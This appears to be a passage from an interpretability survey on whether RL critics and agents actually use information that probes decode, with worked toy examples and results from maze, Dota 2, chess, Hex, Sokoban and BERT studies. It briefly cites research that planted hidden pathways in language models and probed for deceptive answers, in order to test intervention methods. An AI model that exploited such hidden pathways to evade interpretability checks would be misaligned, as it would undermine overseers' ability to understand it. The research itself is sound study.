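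*Represented but Not Used* found a similar gap in a 5×5 grid where three language models could see only the squares next to them. A linear probe ranked the possible moves by how close each would bring the agent to the goal, given what it had seen so far. In 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first while the model's top choice was a worse one.

Changing the hidden state in the direction the probe used for reading had little effect on the model's choice. To find a different direction, the researchers compared hidden states for matched observations in which a square was either blocked or free, and learned how the hidden state normally changes when the value of a move changes. Adding this change in later layers shifted the model's preferences more reliably and raised the smallest model's success rate from 14% to 30%. The best direction for reading information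 may therefore be a poor choice for editing it, and a failed edit doesn't prove that the information is unused.

### Did anyone measure the value?

The mouse and the Heist agent both have critics, since PPO trains one alongside the actor. But the experiments on their hidden activations measured the agents' moves, and none reported the effect on the critic's value estimate. When an edit to channel 55 sends the mouse to an empty square, it shows that the actor uses that channel. The value estimate might change as if there were cheese on the square, or it might not change at all, even if the critic shares the layer with the actor.

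Langosco and colleagues made the closest measurements, but they recorded the critic's value in CoinRun rather than a maze. They compared the value in scenes with and without the coin, and calculated how sensitive it was to each part of the image. In scenes at the end of a level, the value was at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin. They did not edit hidden activations, so the experiment doesn't show what information inside the network produced the value.

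A researcher could reuse Mini and colleagues' edit to test the mouse's critic. With no real cheese in the maze, they could activate channel 55 at a square near the mouse, then at one far away, and record the critic's value each time. If the critic uses the channel to estimate the distance to the cheese, the value should be higher when the activated square is closer. If it relies on the distance to the top-right corner instead, the value should hardly change.

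In Heist, adding a constant to conv4a seems to make the game look further along. If the critic uses the same signal, its value should rise, because the agent would seem to need fewer keys to reach the gem. If the agent switches to the green key but the value stays the same, probably only the actor uses the signal.

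## Future events in Dota 2 and chess agents

Most of the maze probes decoded where an object was. In longer games, researchers have also tried to decode future events, such as a tower falling in Dota 2 or a chess move two turns away. As in Craftax, a probe's good score on these events can be misleading if the current state makes the next event obvious.

### Decoding OpenAI Five's memory

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base, and games last about 40 minutes on average. OpenAI Five controls each hero with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The LSTM's hidden state feeds both the actor and the critic, so the critic receives any information a probe finds there.

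Raiman and colleagues looked for plans in the hidden state because the agent could have stored them in few other places. It chose one basic action at a time and had no built-in way to represent a longer plan. Each training update also reached back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play.

Their probes, which they call hidden state decoders, were small nonlinear networks. The decoders predicted which enemy and allied buildings would fall, where the hero would go, its kills and deaths, its future gold, its wealth rank among its teammates, and which team would win. Most decoders sent no training signal back into the agent, so they could not change what its hidden state contained. The win predictor did send back a small signal, so its accuracy may partly reflect information that it trained the agent to store.

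The decoders' own predictions filled in the labels for events beyond a 34-second training slice, so their errors could enter the labels. For the tower that will fall in 60 seconds, the correct label is 0.61. The slice ends 195 steps before the fall, where a perfect decoder would output about 0.81, and discounting this over the slice's 256 steps gives 0.61. If the decoder outputs 0.4 there instead, the label at the start of the slice is only 0.30. Training corrects such errors near the event first and then at earlier steps, as it does in a critic.

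### How far ahead the decoders could predict

The researchers tested the decoders on 1,000 games that the agent played against itself. They turned each output into a yes-or-no prediction with a threshold chosen on 4,000 other games, then calculated recall and F1. Predictions of the team's own successes were best at about version 10,000 of the agent, while predictions of the enemy's successes kept improving until the last version, 56,000. For each correctly predicted event, they also recorded when the first correct prediction came. The decoders predicted events earlier with later versions of the agent, and the researchers conclude that the agent plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

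The threshold partly determines this figure. If an event is certain, a perfect decoder's output first reaches a threshold θ at

T = ln θ / ln γ

steps before the event. With their γ of 1 − 1/900 and a threshold of 0.5, that is about 623 steps, or 83 seconds. A threshold of 0.78 would allow only 30 seconds, even if the hidden state contained the information much earlier. Counting only correct predictions also favors a decoder that predicts too many events, since some of its early guesses will come true. F1 penalizes false alarms overall, but it doesn't show how many of the early predictions were false alarms. Precision and recall at each distance from the event would be more informative.

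The decoders may have relied on clues in the current game state. In Dota 2, a team can't damage an inner tower until it has destroyed the outer tower in the same lane, so the towers still standing and the heroes' positions narrow down the next target. The published comparison is between versions of the agent and doesn't include a decoder that receives only the current game state. The value could also help predict that some tower will fall soon, because a winning team is more likely to destroy buildings, but it is less useful for predicting which one.

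The researchers also watched the predictions during two games against OG, the reigning world champions. In the first, the decoders predicted an attack on towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to attack them. By then the decoders also predicted attacks on towers inside the enemy base, which came 29 seconds later. In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map and later added one inside the base. When an enemy hero arrived to defend that tower, the prediction of a continued attack disappeared.

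A good estimate of the future would change this way, because the defender made the attack less likely to succeed. But a decoder could produce the same change by detecting that the defender was already there, or that the actor had chosen a new target. Raiman and colleagues did not edit the hidden state, so they did not measure how edits would affect the agent's moves or its value estimate. They replayed the first OG game through different versions of the agent and compared the predicted chances of winning. Earlier versions were less confident, and later ones approached the final version's predictions. Winning is a large part of the agent's reward, so comparing this decoder with the critic would have been particularly useful.

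### AlphaZero and facts about the current position

AlphaZero chooses its moves by searching possible continuations, guided by a network. The network's shared torso has 20 blocks of layers, and its value head estimates the game's result on a scale from −1 to 1. McGrath and colleagues fitted their sparse linear probes to every block at many stages of training, using positions from human games. As controls, they fitted probes to the raw input and to random targets.

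The chess study defines a concept as a function of the network's input, so a program can calculate the labels from the current position alone. One such label is the difference between the two players' piece counts. The number of pieces each player will go on to capture doesn't fit this definition, because it depends on how the game continues.

Some of the labels come close to describing future events. One is whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move. Probes predicted this more accurately in later blocks, which the researchers take as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead. But the label describes a possible event. A good player to move will usually stop the checkmate, so the label is often "yes" even though the checkmate never happens. A probe trained to predict what actually happens would need the label "no" in those games.

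Another probe's errors give a better hint about the difference. This probe predicted the overall score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, gives a position. After the network had trained for 64,000 steps, the probe's R² was above 0.75 from block 10 onwards. The researchers examined its largest errors and found that in all 12 cases where the probe's score was more favorable to White than Stockfish's, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish leaves such captures to its search, so its score still counts the queen, while the probe's score seems to reflect her probable loss.

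Even here, the ability to take the queen is a fact about the current position. To test whether the hidden state also contains a prediction, a researcher could collect positions in which AlphaZero can take a queen but sometimes declines because the capture is a trap. If a probe predicts the later piece count both when AlphaZero takes the queen and when it declines, the hidden state contains more than the fact that the capture is legal.

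The probes also found a pattern like the one in the Heist agent. In well-trained networks, the difference in piece counts was easiest to read in an early block and much harder to read in later blocks. The network may discard the difference after using it in a calculation, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

### Predicting AlphaZero's value from human concepts

McGrath and colleagues also studied the value directly, but without using hidden states. They calculated concepts from the position and fitted a formula to predict the output of the value head:

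v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Each c is a concept, each w is a weight, and tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, as it does in the value head. The fitting procedure minimized the average absolute error over 100,000 positions.

The first version used the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens as concepts. After 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the conventional values of these pieces. The second version used broader concepts from Stockfish, scaled so that their weights were comparable. Material (the worth of the pieces on the board) began to predict the value after about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) began to do so at about 32,000 steps.

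These weights show which concepts correlate with a high value, but not which ones the critic uses. Suppose a critic calculates its value only from mobility, the number of available moves. Players with an extra rook usually have more moves, so a regression on piece counts would give rooks a positive weight even though the critic doesn't use them. Adding mobility to the regression could fix this, but the researcher would have to think of including it.

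The researchers say that their probing measures correlation, not causation, so a probe may have found something that merely accompanies the human concept. They add that changing the position is not a simple solution, because one edit can change two concepts at once. For example, if the opponent can capture a queen that shields its king from attack, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check. Editing the hidden state avoids this problem but could produce activations that never occur in play.

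### Testing presence and use in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied AlphaZero agents on a 9×9 board. They tested separately whether the network represented nine useful patterns and whether the agent could exploit them. One pattern is the bridge, in which two of a player's pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

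To test whether the network represented each pattern, the researchers generated 2,500 boards per pattern and fitted linear probes to every layer. They subtracted the accuracy of control probes, trained on boards with the cells rearranged, from the accuracy of these probes and found that the network represented the patterns well. To test whether the agent could use each pattern, they built 100 boards per pattern on which the agent had to respond correctly to an attack or lose. By the end of training, the agent could use all the patterns that help a player connect pieces.

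The agent's play began to improve before the probe results did. The search apparently found the right replies first, and the network learned them later by training on the search's choices. An agent with search can therefore pass the test for use before its network represents the pattern well. Lovering and colleagues say they did not show a causal link between the representation and the agent's play. They also point out that in every test the agent had to stop an opponent who was about to win, so a general habit of blocking might have been enough to pass.

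The test for use measured moves and wins, not value, which makes one result hard to interpret. In 25% of the tests with "dead" cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, the trained agent still filled one. This may not mean that it failed to understand the pattern. If the agent is already certain to win or lose, a wasted move changes nothing, and an accurate critic should give the same value with or without that move.

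The value could also explain some of the probes' success. Patterns that a player could use to win at once were easiest to read in the last layers, while the same patterns in less decisive positions were easiest to read in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that the decisive patterns need more layers to compute or feed more directly into the choice of move. The probes may also have partly detected that a player was about to win. The researchers built the decisive examples by connecting the pattern to the edges of the board, so scattering its pieces to make a negative example would often remove the win too. Comparing boards with equal values would test this.

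### Decoding Leela's later moves

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program modeled on AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its network without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer with a separate hidden state for each of the 64 squares, and its policy and value heads share these layers. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't. Each puzzle has one winning line, in which the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

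Their probe predicted the square where the third move ends. It gave each square y a score

s(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1) + c

where h_y is the hidden state at that square, h_1 is the hidden state at the square where the first move ends, and U, V and c are learned. The probe predicted the square with the highest score. It was right in 92% of puzzles after layer 12, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network was right in 15%.

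This label concerns future moves more directly than AlphaZero's concepts do, but it comes from the best line of play rather than from a record of a game. It matches what the network will do only if the opponent plays the expected reply and the network then finds the third move. The puzzles also have unusually clear continuations, so the 92% doesn't apply to ordinary positions.

Jenner and colleagues then tested whether this information affects the first move. They made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, and copied the resulting hidden state at one square into a run on the original position. Doing this at the third move's square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect at any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

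They also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often moves it from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. So the actor uses information about the third move, at least in these puzzles. They did not measure how the value changed.

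*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probe accuracy fell with distance but stayed above that of an untrained network, even for the seventh move. The probes became much less accurate at the last layer, and Cruz suggests that the policy and value heads rely mainly on the next move by that point. In other puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares used in one line often made the network choose the other. These disruption tests again measured the choice of move.

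More recently, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found features that track the value itself. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, they approximated the layers of a later Leela network with large sets of features, only a few of which are active at once. When one feature in layer 14 was active, the predicted value was above 0.8 in 89.9% of sampled cases. When another was active, the value was below −0.8 in 83.1% of cases. The value can therefore be read near the output, but these features don't show which future events it comes from. Other features correspond to specific facts, such as the squares a bishop controls or an opposing rook defends. Lin and colleagues measured how removing features changed the probabilities of moves, but not how it changed the value.

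### When the network finds a win but the value stays low

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the policy head to the intermediate layers of the Leela network that Jenner's group had studied. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favored the solution but the final output didn't. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and disrupting that move's square still made the correct first move less likely.

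The researchers attribute the mistakes to a preference for safe moves in the last layers. When they changed the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. This result is evidence about the actor, but they also report the critic's estimates. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the critic gave a higher chance of winning after the solution than after the network's chosen move. They got these estimates by giving the network the position after each move, so the critic didn't have to look ahead to that move.

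Its estimates before the move were much less accurate. The researchers give detailed figures for several puzzles, including these four:

| Puzzle | Probability of playing the solution | Chance of winning before the move | After the solution | After the network's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate in two moves | 5.8% | 1.4% | 99.8% | 0.3% |
| Rook sacrifice that wins a queen | 31.6% | 20.0% | 99.5% | 0.9% |
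| Pawn sacrifice that wins a queen | 11.2% | 1.8% | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Queen sacrifice that leads to checkmate | 28.7% | 12.3% | 100.0% | 0.3% |

Value depends on the policy, so a low estimate can be correct for an agent that will probably miss the win. But if the agent sampled its moves from the policy head's probabilities, its chance of winning would be the average of the chances after each move, weighted by those probabilities. This average is about 6%, 32%, 12% and 29% in the four puzzles, and the critic's estimate is lower in every one. The estimates are even further from the results of the games that trained the critic, because those games used search, which nearly always solves these puzzles.

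The first puzzle is the most informative. Removing the single connection from the third move's square to the first move's square lowered the solution's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the network contained information about the later move that affected the actor. Yet the critic estimated only a 1.4% chance of winning in a position with a forced checkmate. The critic may not use this information, or it may give more weight to other signs that the player is losing.

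To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to remove the same connection and record the value. If the chance of winning fell from 1.4% towards zero, the critic would be using at least some of the information about the checkmate. Sandmann and colleagues measured the effect of their edits on the chosen move but not on the value.

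## Testing whether the value depends on the decoded outcome

Almost any large disturbance inside a network changes its output, so a change in the value after an edit doesn't by itself show that the value depends on the decoded outcome. The test also needs a prediction of how much the value should change.

### How much the value should change

A critic uses a decoded outcome if editing the represented outcome, and nothing else, changes the value by the amount the outcome's worth implies. Suppose the mouse will reach a goal on move k with probability P, and the edit replaces that goal with a different one. The predicted change is

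ΔV = P · γ^(k−1) · (new worth − old worth)

In the running example, the mouse is certain to reach the cheese on the fourth move, so turning the cheese into a coin should lower the value from 1 to 0.5, a change of (1/2)³ × (4 − 8) = −0.5.

It matters that the edit changes the goal and nothing else. A coin on the third move is also worth 1, so an edit that changed the goal and brought it one move closer should leave the value unchanged.

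A real critic makes errors, so it helps to first show it an unedited maze with a coin four moves away. If it outputs 0.6, the edit should change the value to 0.6. If it outputs 1, the critic has not learned the difference, so we can't expect an edit to reveal it.

### Two critics with equally accurate probes

Two toy critics each have two activations. The tagged critic stores the finished value v and a tag c, which is 1 for cheese and −1 for coin, but its output depends only on v. The summing critic stores the discounted reward from cheese, a, and the discounted reward from coins, b, and outputs their sum.

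| | Tagged critic (v, c) | Summing critic (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | V = v | V = a + b |
| Cheese on the fourth move | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Coin on the third move | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| First state after turning the cheese into a coin | (1, −1) | (0, 0.5) |
| Value after the edit | 1 | 0.5 |

A probe can identify the goal perfectly in both critics, from the sign of c or from whether a is larger than b. It also passes a value-matched comparison in both. Only the edit distinguishes the critics, because it changes the summing critic's value but not the tagged critic's.

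A tag like c could exist because the actor uses it or because an earlier layer used it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls the second kind of information "leftover".

A null result therefore applies only to the layer that the researcher edited. The small network described earlier computed V = 4d + 4·max(0, d + g − 1), where g is 1 for cheese and 0 for coin, and d is the discount. With d = 1/8, changing g from 1 to 0 in the first hidden layer lowers the value from 1 to 0.5, as the definition requires. If a later layer also contained a copy of g that the network didn't use to compute V, editing that copy would not change the value.

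### Editing along a probe direction

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which activations to change. What the researcher has is a linear probe with weights p, whose score p·h is high for one outcome and low for the other. Taufeeque and colleagues used the smallest edit that moves this score to a chosen level α. The shortest route is along p itself:

h′ = h + p (α − p·h) / |p|²

where |p|² is the sum of the squared probe weights. If the edited layer feeds a linear output V = w·h + b, the value changes by

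ΔV = (α − p·h)(w·p) / |p|²

This formula can give a false positive. Suppose that in the probe's training data, states leading to the cheese usually had higher values. A probe on the tagged critic would then benefit from putting some weight on v, for example p = (0.6, 0.8). The output weights are w = (1, 0), and |p|² is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Moving the score from −1 (coin) to 1 (cheese) raises the value by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, although the value doesn't depend on the tag. This happens because the correlation gave the probe some weight on v, so the edit changed v directly.

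The same formula can also fail to detect that the critic uses the outcome. For the summing critic, the obvious probe compares a with b, so p = (1, −1), while the output weights are w = (1, 1), which makes w·p = 0. Starting from (1, 0), the smallest edit that changes the probe's score to that of a coin on the fourth move produces (0.25, 0.75). These still add up to 1, so the critic's value doesn't change.

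Value matching does not solve this problem in the last hidden layer. If the cheese states and coin states have the same average value, moving along the difference between their average hidden states cannot change a linear output. Matching the states on distance causes the opposite error. In the tagged critic, a coin on the fourth move is (0.5, −1) and a cheese on the fourth move is (1, 1), so adding the coin-minus-cheese difference lowers the value by 0.5, but only because v differs.

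In this layer, the effect of an edit can be calculated from w and the chosen direction, so running the network adds no information. Reward models, which give a text a single score and are used to train language models, may provide an example. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, studied two with linear outputs like a critic's. In one, Nadaf added directions for six concepts, including "agreement" and "formality", to the hidden state and measured how fast the score rose. For every concept, this slope was between 2.8 and 3 times the cosine between the concept's direction and the output weights. The geometry of the output alone would produce a nearly constant ratio, so the slopes may add little to the cosines.

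Edits to earlier layers are more informative because the network may still represent the goal and the distance separately at that stage, and the later layers have to combine them.

### Swapping activations between matched states

Another way to edit a network is to swap activations between runs on two mazes, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese channels. The copied activations have values the network produces in a normal run.

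Copying an entire layer of a plain feedforward critic always reproduces the other maze's value, whatever the critic uses, so the researcher has to copy only the part that seems to represent the goal. A good choice of mazes is the familiar pair with equal values. In the small network with activations g and d, the swaps give:

| Activations | g | d | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese on the fourth move | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
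| Coin on the third move | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Cheese run with the coin run's g | 0 | 1/8 | 0.5 |
| Coin run with the cheese run's g | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |

The predicted values, 0.5 and 2, differ from the value in either original run. If the swap had only copied an already computed value, the output would have stayed at 1.

Swapping along a single direction, rather than copying whole activations, can still mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a direction can combine a part of the hidden state that varies but has no effect with a dormant part that has an effect but normally does not vary. For example, the tagged critic could have a third activation u that is 0 in every real maze, with V = v + u/2. The two runs differ by 2 in c and not at all in u, but swapping along a direction that weights c and u equally lowers both by 1. The tag goes from 1 to 0 and u goes from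 0 to −1, so the value falls from 1 to 0.5, exactly as predicted, even though this critic ignores the tag.

Comparing the partial swap with a swap of the whole layer catches some of these cases. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes one in a language model, where swapping along an illusory direction reduced the model's preference for the right word by 46.7%, while swapping the whole layer gave −8% on the same scale. Part of a layer should not normally have a much larger effect than the whole layer. But the paper also notes that an illusory direction can match the whole-layer effect exactly, so an effect of plausible size does not rule out an illusory direction.

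### Erasing the outcome

A researcher can also try to remove the outcome, rather than change it, and see whether the output gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with the language model BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They fitted a linear probe, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until new linear probes did no better than always guessing the most common label.

A probe on BERT's hidden states predicted with 85.1% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. But erasing this information slightly raised BERT's word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing detailed part-of-speech information lowered that accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much erasing the property reduced word-prediction accuracy.

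*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for removing everything a linear probe could use while changing the hidden state as little as possible:

r(h) = h − M⁺ Q M (h − E[h])

Here M rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Q picks out the directions that vary with the outcome, and M⁺ reverses the rescaling. The paper proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every outcome has the same average hidden state.

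This theorem implies that applying LEACE to a critic's last hidden layer makes the average value the same for every outcome, whether or not the critic uses the outcome, because the value is a linear function of that layer. Suppose the tagged critic's values average 3 in cheese states and 1 in coin states, with equal numbers of each. After erasure both averages are 2, even though the critic never used the tag.

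With two outcomes, the formula implies that the output weights affect the change in value only through the covariance between value and outcome. If the researcher matches the states on value, this covariance is 0 and erasure doesn't change any state's value, even in the summing critic. Erasure in the last hidden layer therefore measures whether value and outcome are correlated, which the researcher could check without erasing anything. As with edits along a direction, erasing from an earlier layer is better.

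*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear probes may still succeed after LEACE. The critic's later layers may likewise recover the outcome nonlinearly, so an unchanged value could mean that the critic used information LEACE left behind.

Erasing the outcome also gives no clear prediction to test. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) note in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that no real sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. Similarly, it is unclear what a critic should output when the mouse is four moves from a goal of no particular kind. Switching the outcome to "coin" instead gives a definite prediction of 0.5.

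They compared the two approaches in BERT using separately trained probes. An edit is complete if a probe for the edited property gives the new answer, and selective if probes for other properties give the same answers as before. In the last layer, the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity was 0.83 for a method that switched singular to plural and 0.46 for one that used the same classifiers to erase the distinction. No method was reliable in every layer. In a maze, the same check would test whether one probe now decodes a coin while another still decodes a distance of four moves.

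### Unnatural activations

An edited hidden state may be one that the network never produces, so its effect may be weak evidence about how the network normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this can happen even when every copied number comes from a natural hidden state. Suppose the natural hidden states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They also found that three common types of intervention on real networks produce hidden states that differ from the natural ones.

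Setting g to a value that doesn't correspond to a real object can be misleading, depending on the later layers. In the small network with d = 1/8, setting g to −1 isn't misleading, because the ReLU unit is already off and the value is 0.5, the same as for a real coin. Setting g to 2 is misleading, because it gives a value of 5, more than for a cheese on the second move.

An edited state's distance from natural states is therefore a poor warning sign. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all ordinary test prompts, but edits could switch them on. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", distance to the nearest natural states was worse than chance at identifying edits that gave the right answer through a planted pathway.

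A test on the later layers worked better. The researchers limited each later unit to the range it covers in normal runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. This detected most edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when individual units left their normal range, but was much less reliable when only the combination of units was unusual. Applying the test to a critic would mean limiting later activations to their range in real coin states and checking whether the value still falls to 0.5.

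Edits optimized to produce a desired answer need particular care. When pathways were visible at the level of single units, 81% to 100% of one such method's successes on the "he" or "she" task came mainly through those pathways. If a researcher trained an edit to lower a critic's value by 0.5, a change of 0.5 would prove very little.

This does not make all interventions suspect. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task, but only when the researchers barred the edits from using the direction known to work.

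### Redundant copies and collateral damage

An edit can fail because the network has another copy of the information. If a critic stores "cheese" in two places and a later unit takes the larger of the two, changing either one alone has no effect. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that some of their edits failed because the activations for other squares still contradicted the edited one.

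More generally, a component's direct contribution to the output may not predict the effect of replacing it, as Nadaf found in two reward models. Each model's output is a sum of contributions from 64 components, so Nadaf could compare the two measures for each component. Their rank correlation averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, across only three pairs of texts per model. In one example, the last three feedforward layers made the largest direct contributions, but replacing them had almost no effect, while replacing the first feedforward layer had the largest effect. Nadaf attributes this to other paths, which can compensate for a late component but not for an early one.

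After the edit, the researcher can look for the outcome again with a new probe on a later layer. If that probe still decodes "cheese", the edit was incomplete, and an unchanged value is not evidence that the value doesn't depend on the outcome. The researcher can edit more locations, but each one makes the edit less specific.

Large edits may destroy other information, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. If random removal does as much harm, there is no evidence that the network used the property.

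Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments and found that the original method often failed this control. These are their results for words' grammatical roles, where BERT's normal accuracy was 94.1%:

| Erasure method | Accuracy after erasing the roles | Accuracy after random removal |
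|---|---|---|
| Original method | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 93.7% |

The original method removed hundreds of directions, and removing even random directions in that quantity severely damaged the model. Mean projection, which uses the differences between group averages, and LEACE removed only 41 directions. They caused less damage, but it was more clearly due to the loss of information about grammatical roles.

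Elazar and colleagues use another control in which they restore the erased label and retrain the later layers. If accuracy recovers, the missing label can explain the drop. But for broad parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, above the original 94.1%, so the retrained layers had evidently learned to use the label in a new way. A critic retrained this way might also learn to use an outcome it did not use before.

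### When the action changes but the value does not

In a shared torso, an edit can turn the mouse towards the coin, much as edits redirected the Heist agent, while the value stays at 1. This suggests that the actor uses the edited information and the critic does not, at least in that layer.

The researcher should record the action and the value in the same run. If the edit changes the action but not the value, a weak edit is a less likely explanation for the unchanged value. The critic could still have a separate copy of the outcome, and a probe on the later layers that serve only the critic could check for one.

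Experimenters should record the value before the agent moves, because an edit that changes the agent's action soon changes what it observes too. If the mouse walks towards the coin and the value falls three moves later, the critic may be responding to the mouse's new position. In a recurrent agent, the edit also persists in memory, which makes its direct effect on the value even harder to separate from the effect of the new position.

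### The gap between decodable and used information

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a mismatch between what probes can decode and what affects the output in vision models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the hidden states at the objects' positions, but replacing those states did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the states at those positions changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count. Editing only the layer with the best probe score could therefore miss a layer that affects the output.

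*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a language model's activations into features and edited the ones that a probe for truthful or deceptive answers relied on. Many of these features helped the probe but did not drive the model's behavior.

Learned game simulators are closer to critics, since they predict what comes next. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) studied IRIS, a network that predicts future frames of Atari games, and shifted its hidden state in Breakout along probe directions for the positions of the ball and the paddle. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97 for both the ball and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations.

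This is not enough to meet the definition of use. A larger edit in almost any direction that affects the output will change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The measurements also show only that the predictions changed, not that the predicted ball moved where the edit implied.

Liu and Chen (2026) ran a stricter test in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. Their network simulates two colliding objects and has 192 numbers in its hidden state. They first confirmed that it could predict the right future when shown an object with a changed velocity. Then they edited the hidden state once, within a four-dimensional subspace, and let the network run for 12 steps without further input.

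The velocity edits produced the intended future in two of three newly trained networks and narrowly failed one of the two sets of tests in the third. Random edits of the same size failed in all three. Edits to an object's position passed the basic accuracy test in all three networks used to develop the method. Random edits and no edit at all also passed that test, so passing it doesn't show that the position edits worked.

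The same thing could happen with a critic when the reward is far away. A cheese on the eighth move contributes 8 × (1/2)⁷ ≈ 0.06 to the value, and a coin contributes about 0.03, so changing the decoded goal from one to the other should change the value by only about 0.03. If the researcher accepts any result within 0.05 of the prediction, an edit that has no effect would pass the test. The goals should be close enough, or different enough in worth, that the predicted change is much larger than the critic's usual error.

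### Changing what the outcome is worth

Psychologists study a similar question in animals using outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food, so the rat cannot learn anything new about the consequences. If it presses less than a rat whose food kept its appeal, its behavior depends on the expected food and on what that food is now worth. This test does not transfer directly to a frozen critic. If a programmer changes the cheese's reward from 8 to 4 after training, neither the critic's weights nor the image of the maze changes, so the value stays the same. Even the summing critic would fail the test, because the number 8 is built into the way it computes a. A frozen critic can respond to the change only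 if its input indicates the reward, for example through a number displayed beside the cheese or, for a critic with memory, through recently observed rewards. If the displayed number had varied during training, changing it from 8 to 4 should halve the critic's value when the mouse is heading for the cheese and leave that value unchanged when the mouse is heading for the coin, as long as the mouse does not change course.

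## How a Sokoban agent's planned moves relate to its value

Researchers have probed one type of Sokoban agent, edited its hidden state and worked out part of its algorithm from the weights. They can often tell where it will push a box dozens of moves later. It is less clear how much the critic's value depends on those planned moves, because the researchers measured the effect of their edits on the agent's actions but not on the value.

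### The game and the network

Each Sokoban level has four boxes and four targets. The agent can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the level impossible to solve. In Taufeeque and colleagues' version, the agent loses 0.1 on every step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, and gains 10 for finishing the level. The discount factor is 0.97, and test episodes stop after 120 steps.

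The agent's architecture, DRC (deep repeating ConvLSTM), comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), which cited the agent's performance as evidence that it plans. The DRC runs its three recurrent layers three times before each move and carries their memory over to the next move. A layer of 256 ReLU units then feeds two linear heads, one for the action and one for the value, so the actor and the critic share everything but the heads.

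Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network for 2 billion steps. It solves 99.3% of ordinary test levels but only 42.8% of a set chosen to be hard. Bush and colleagues trained a separate network with the same architecture for 250 million steps, using a symbolic board instead of an image, and list a step penalty of 0.01 instead of 0.1. The two groups' numbers are therefore not directly comparable, though their findings support each other.

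### What an accurate value would depend on

Suppose one box is left and the agent will push it onto a target on step k. That push earns 1 for the box and 10 for the level, and every step costs 0.1, so

V = 11γ^(k−1) − 0.1(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.97, this gives:

| Situation | Value |
|---|---|
| Final push on the next step | 10.90 |
| Final push in 10 steps | 7.49 |
| Final push in 20 steps | 4.65 |
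| Final push in 40 steps | 1.01 |
| Level impossible, 100 steps left | −3.17 |

The formula has no term for the target, so if the box could reach either of two targets in ten steps, the value is 7.49 for both. Researchers therefore get pairs of states with equal values without any effort, but representing which target the agent will use would do little to improve the critic's value predictions.

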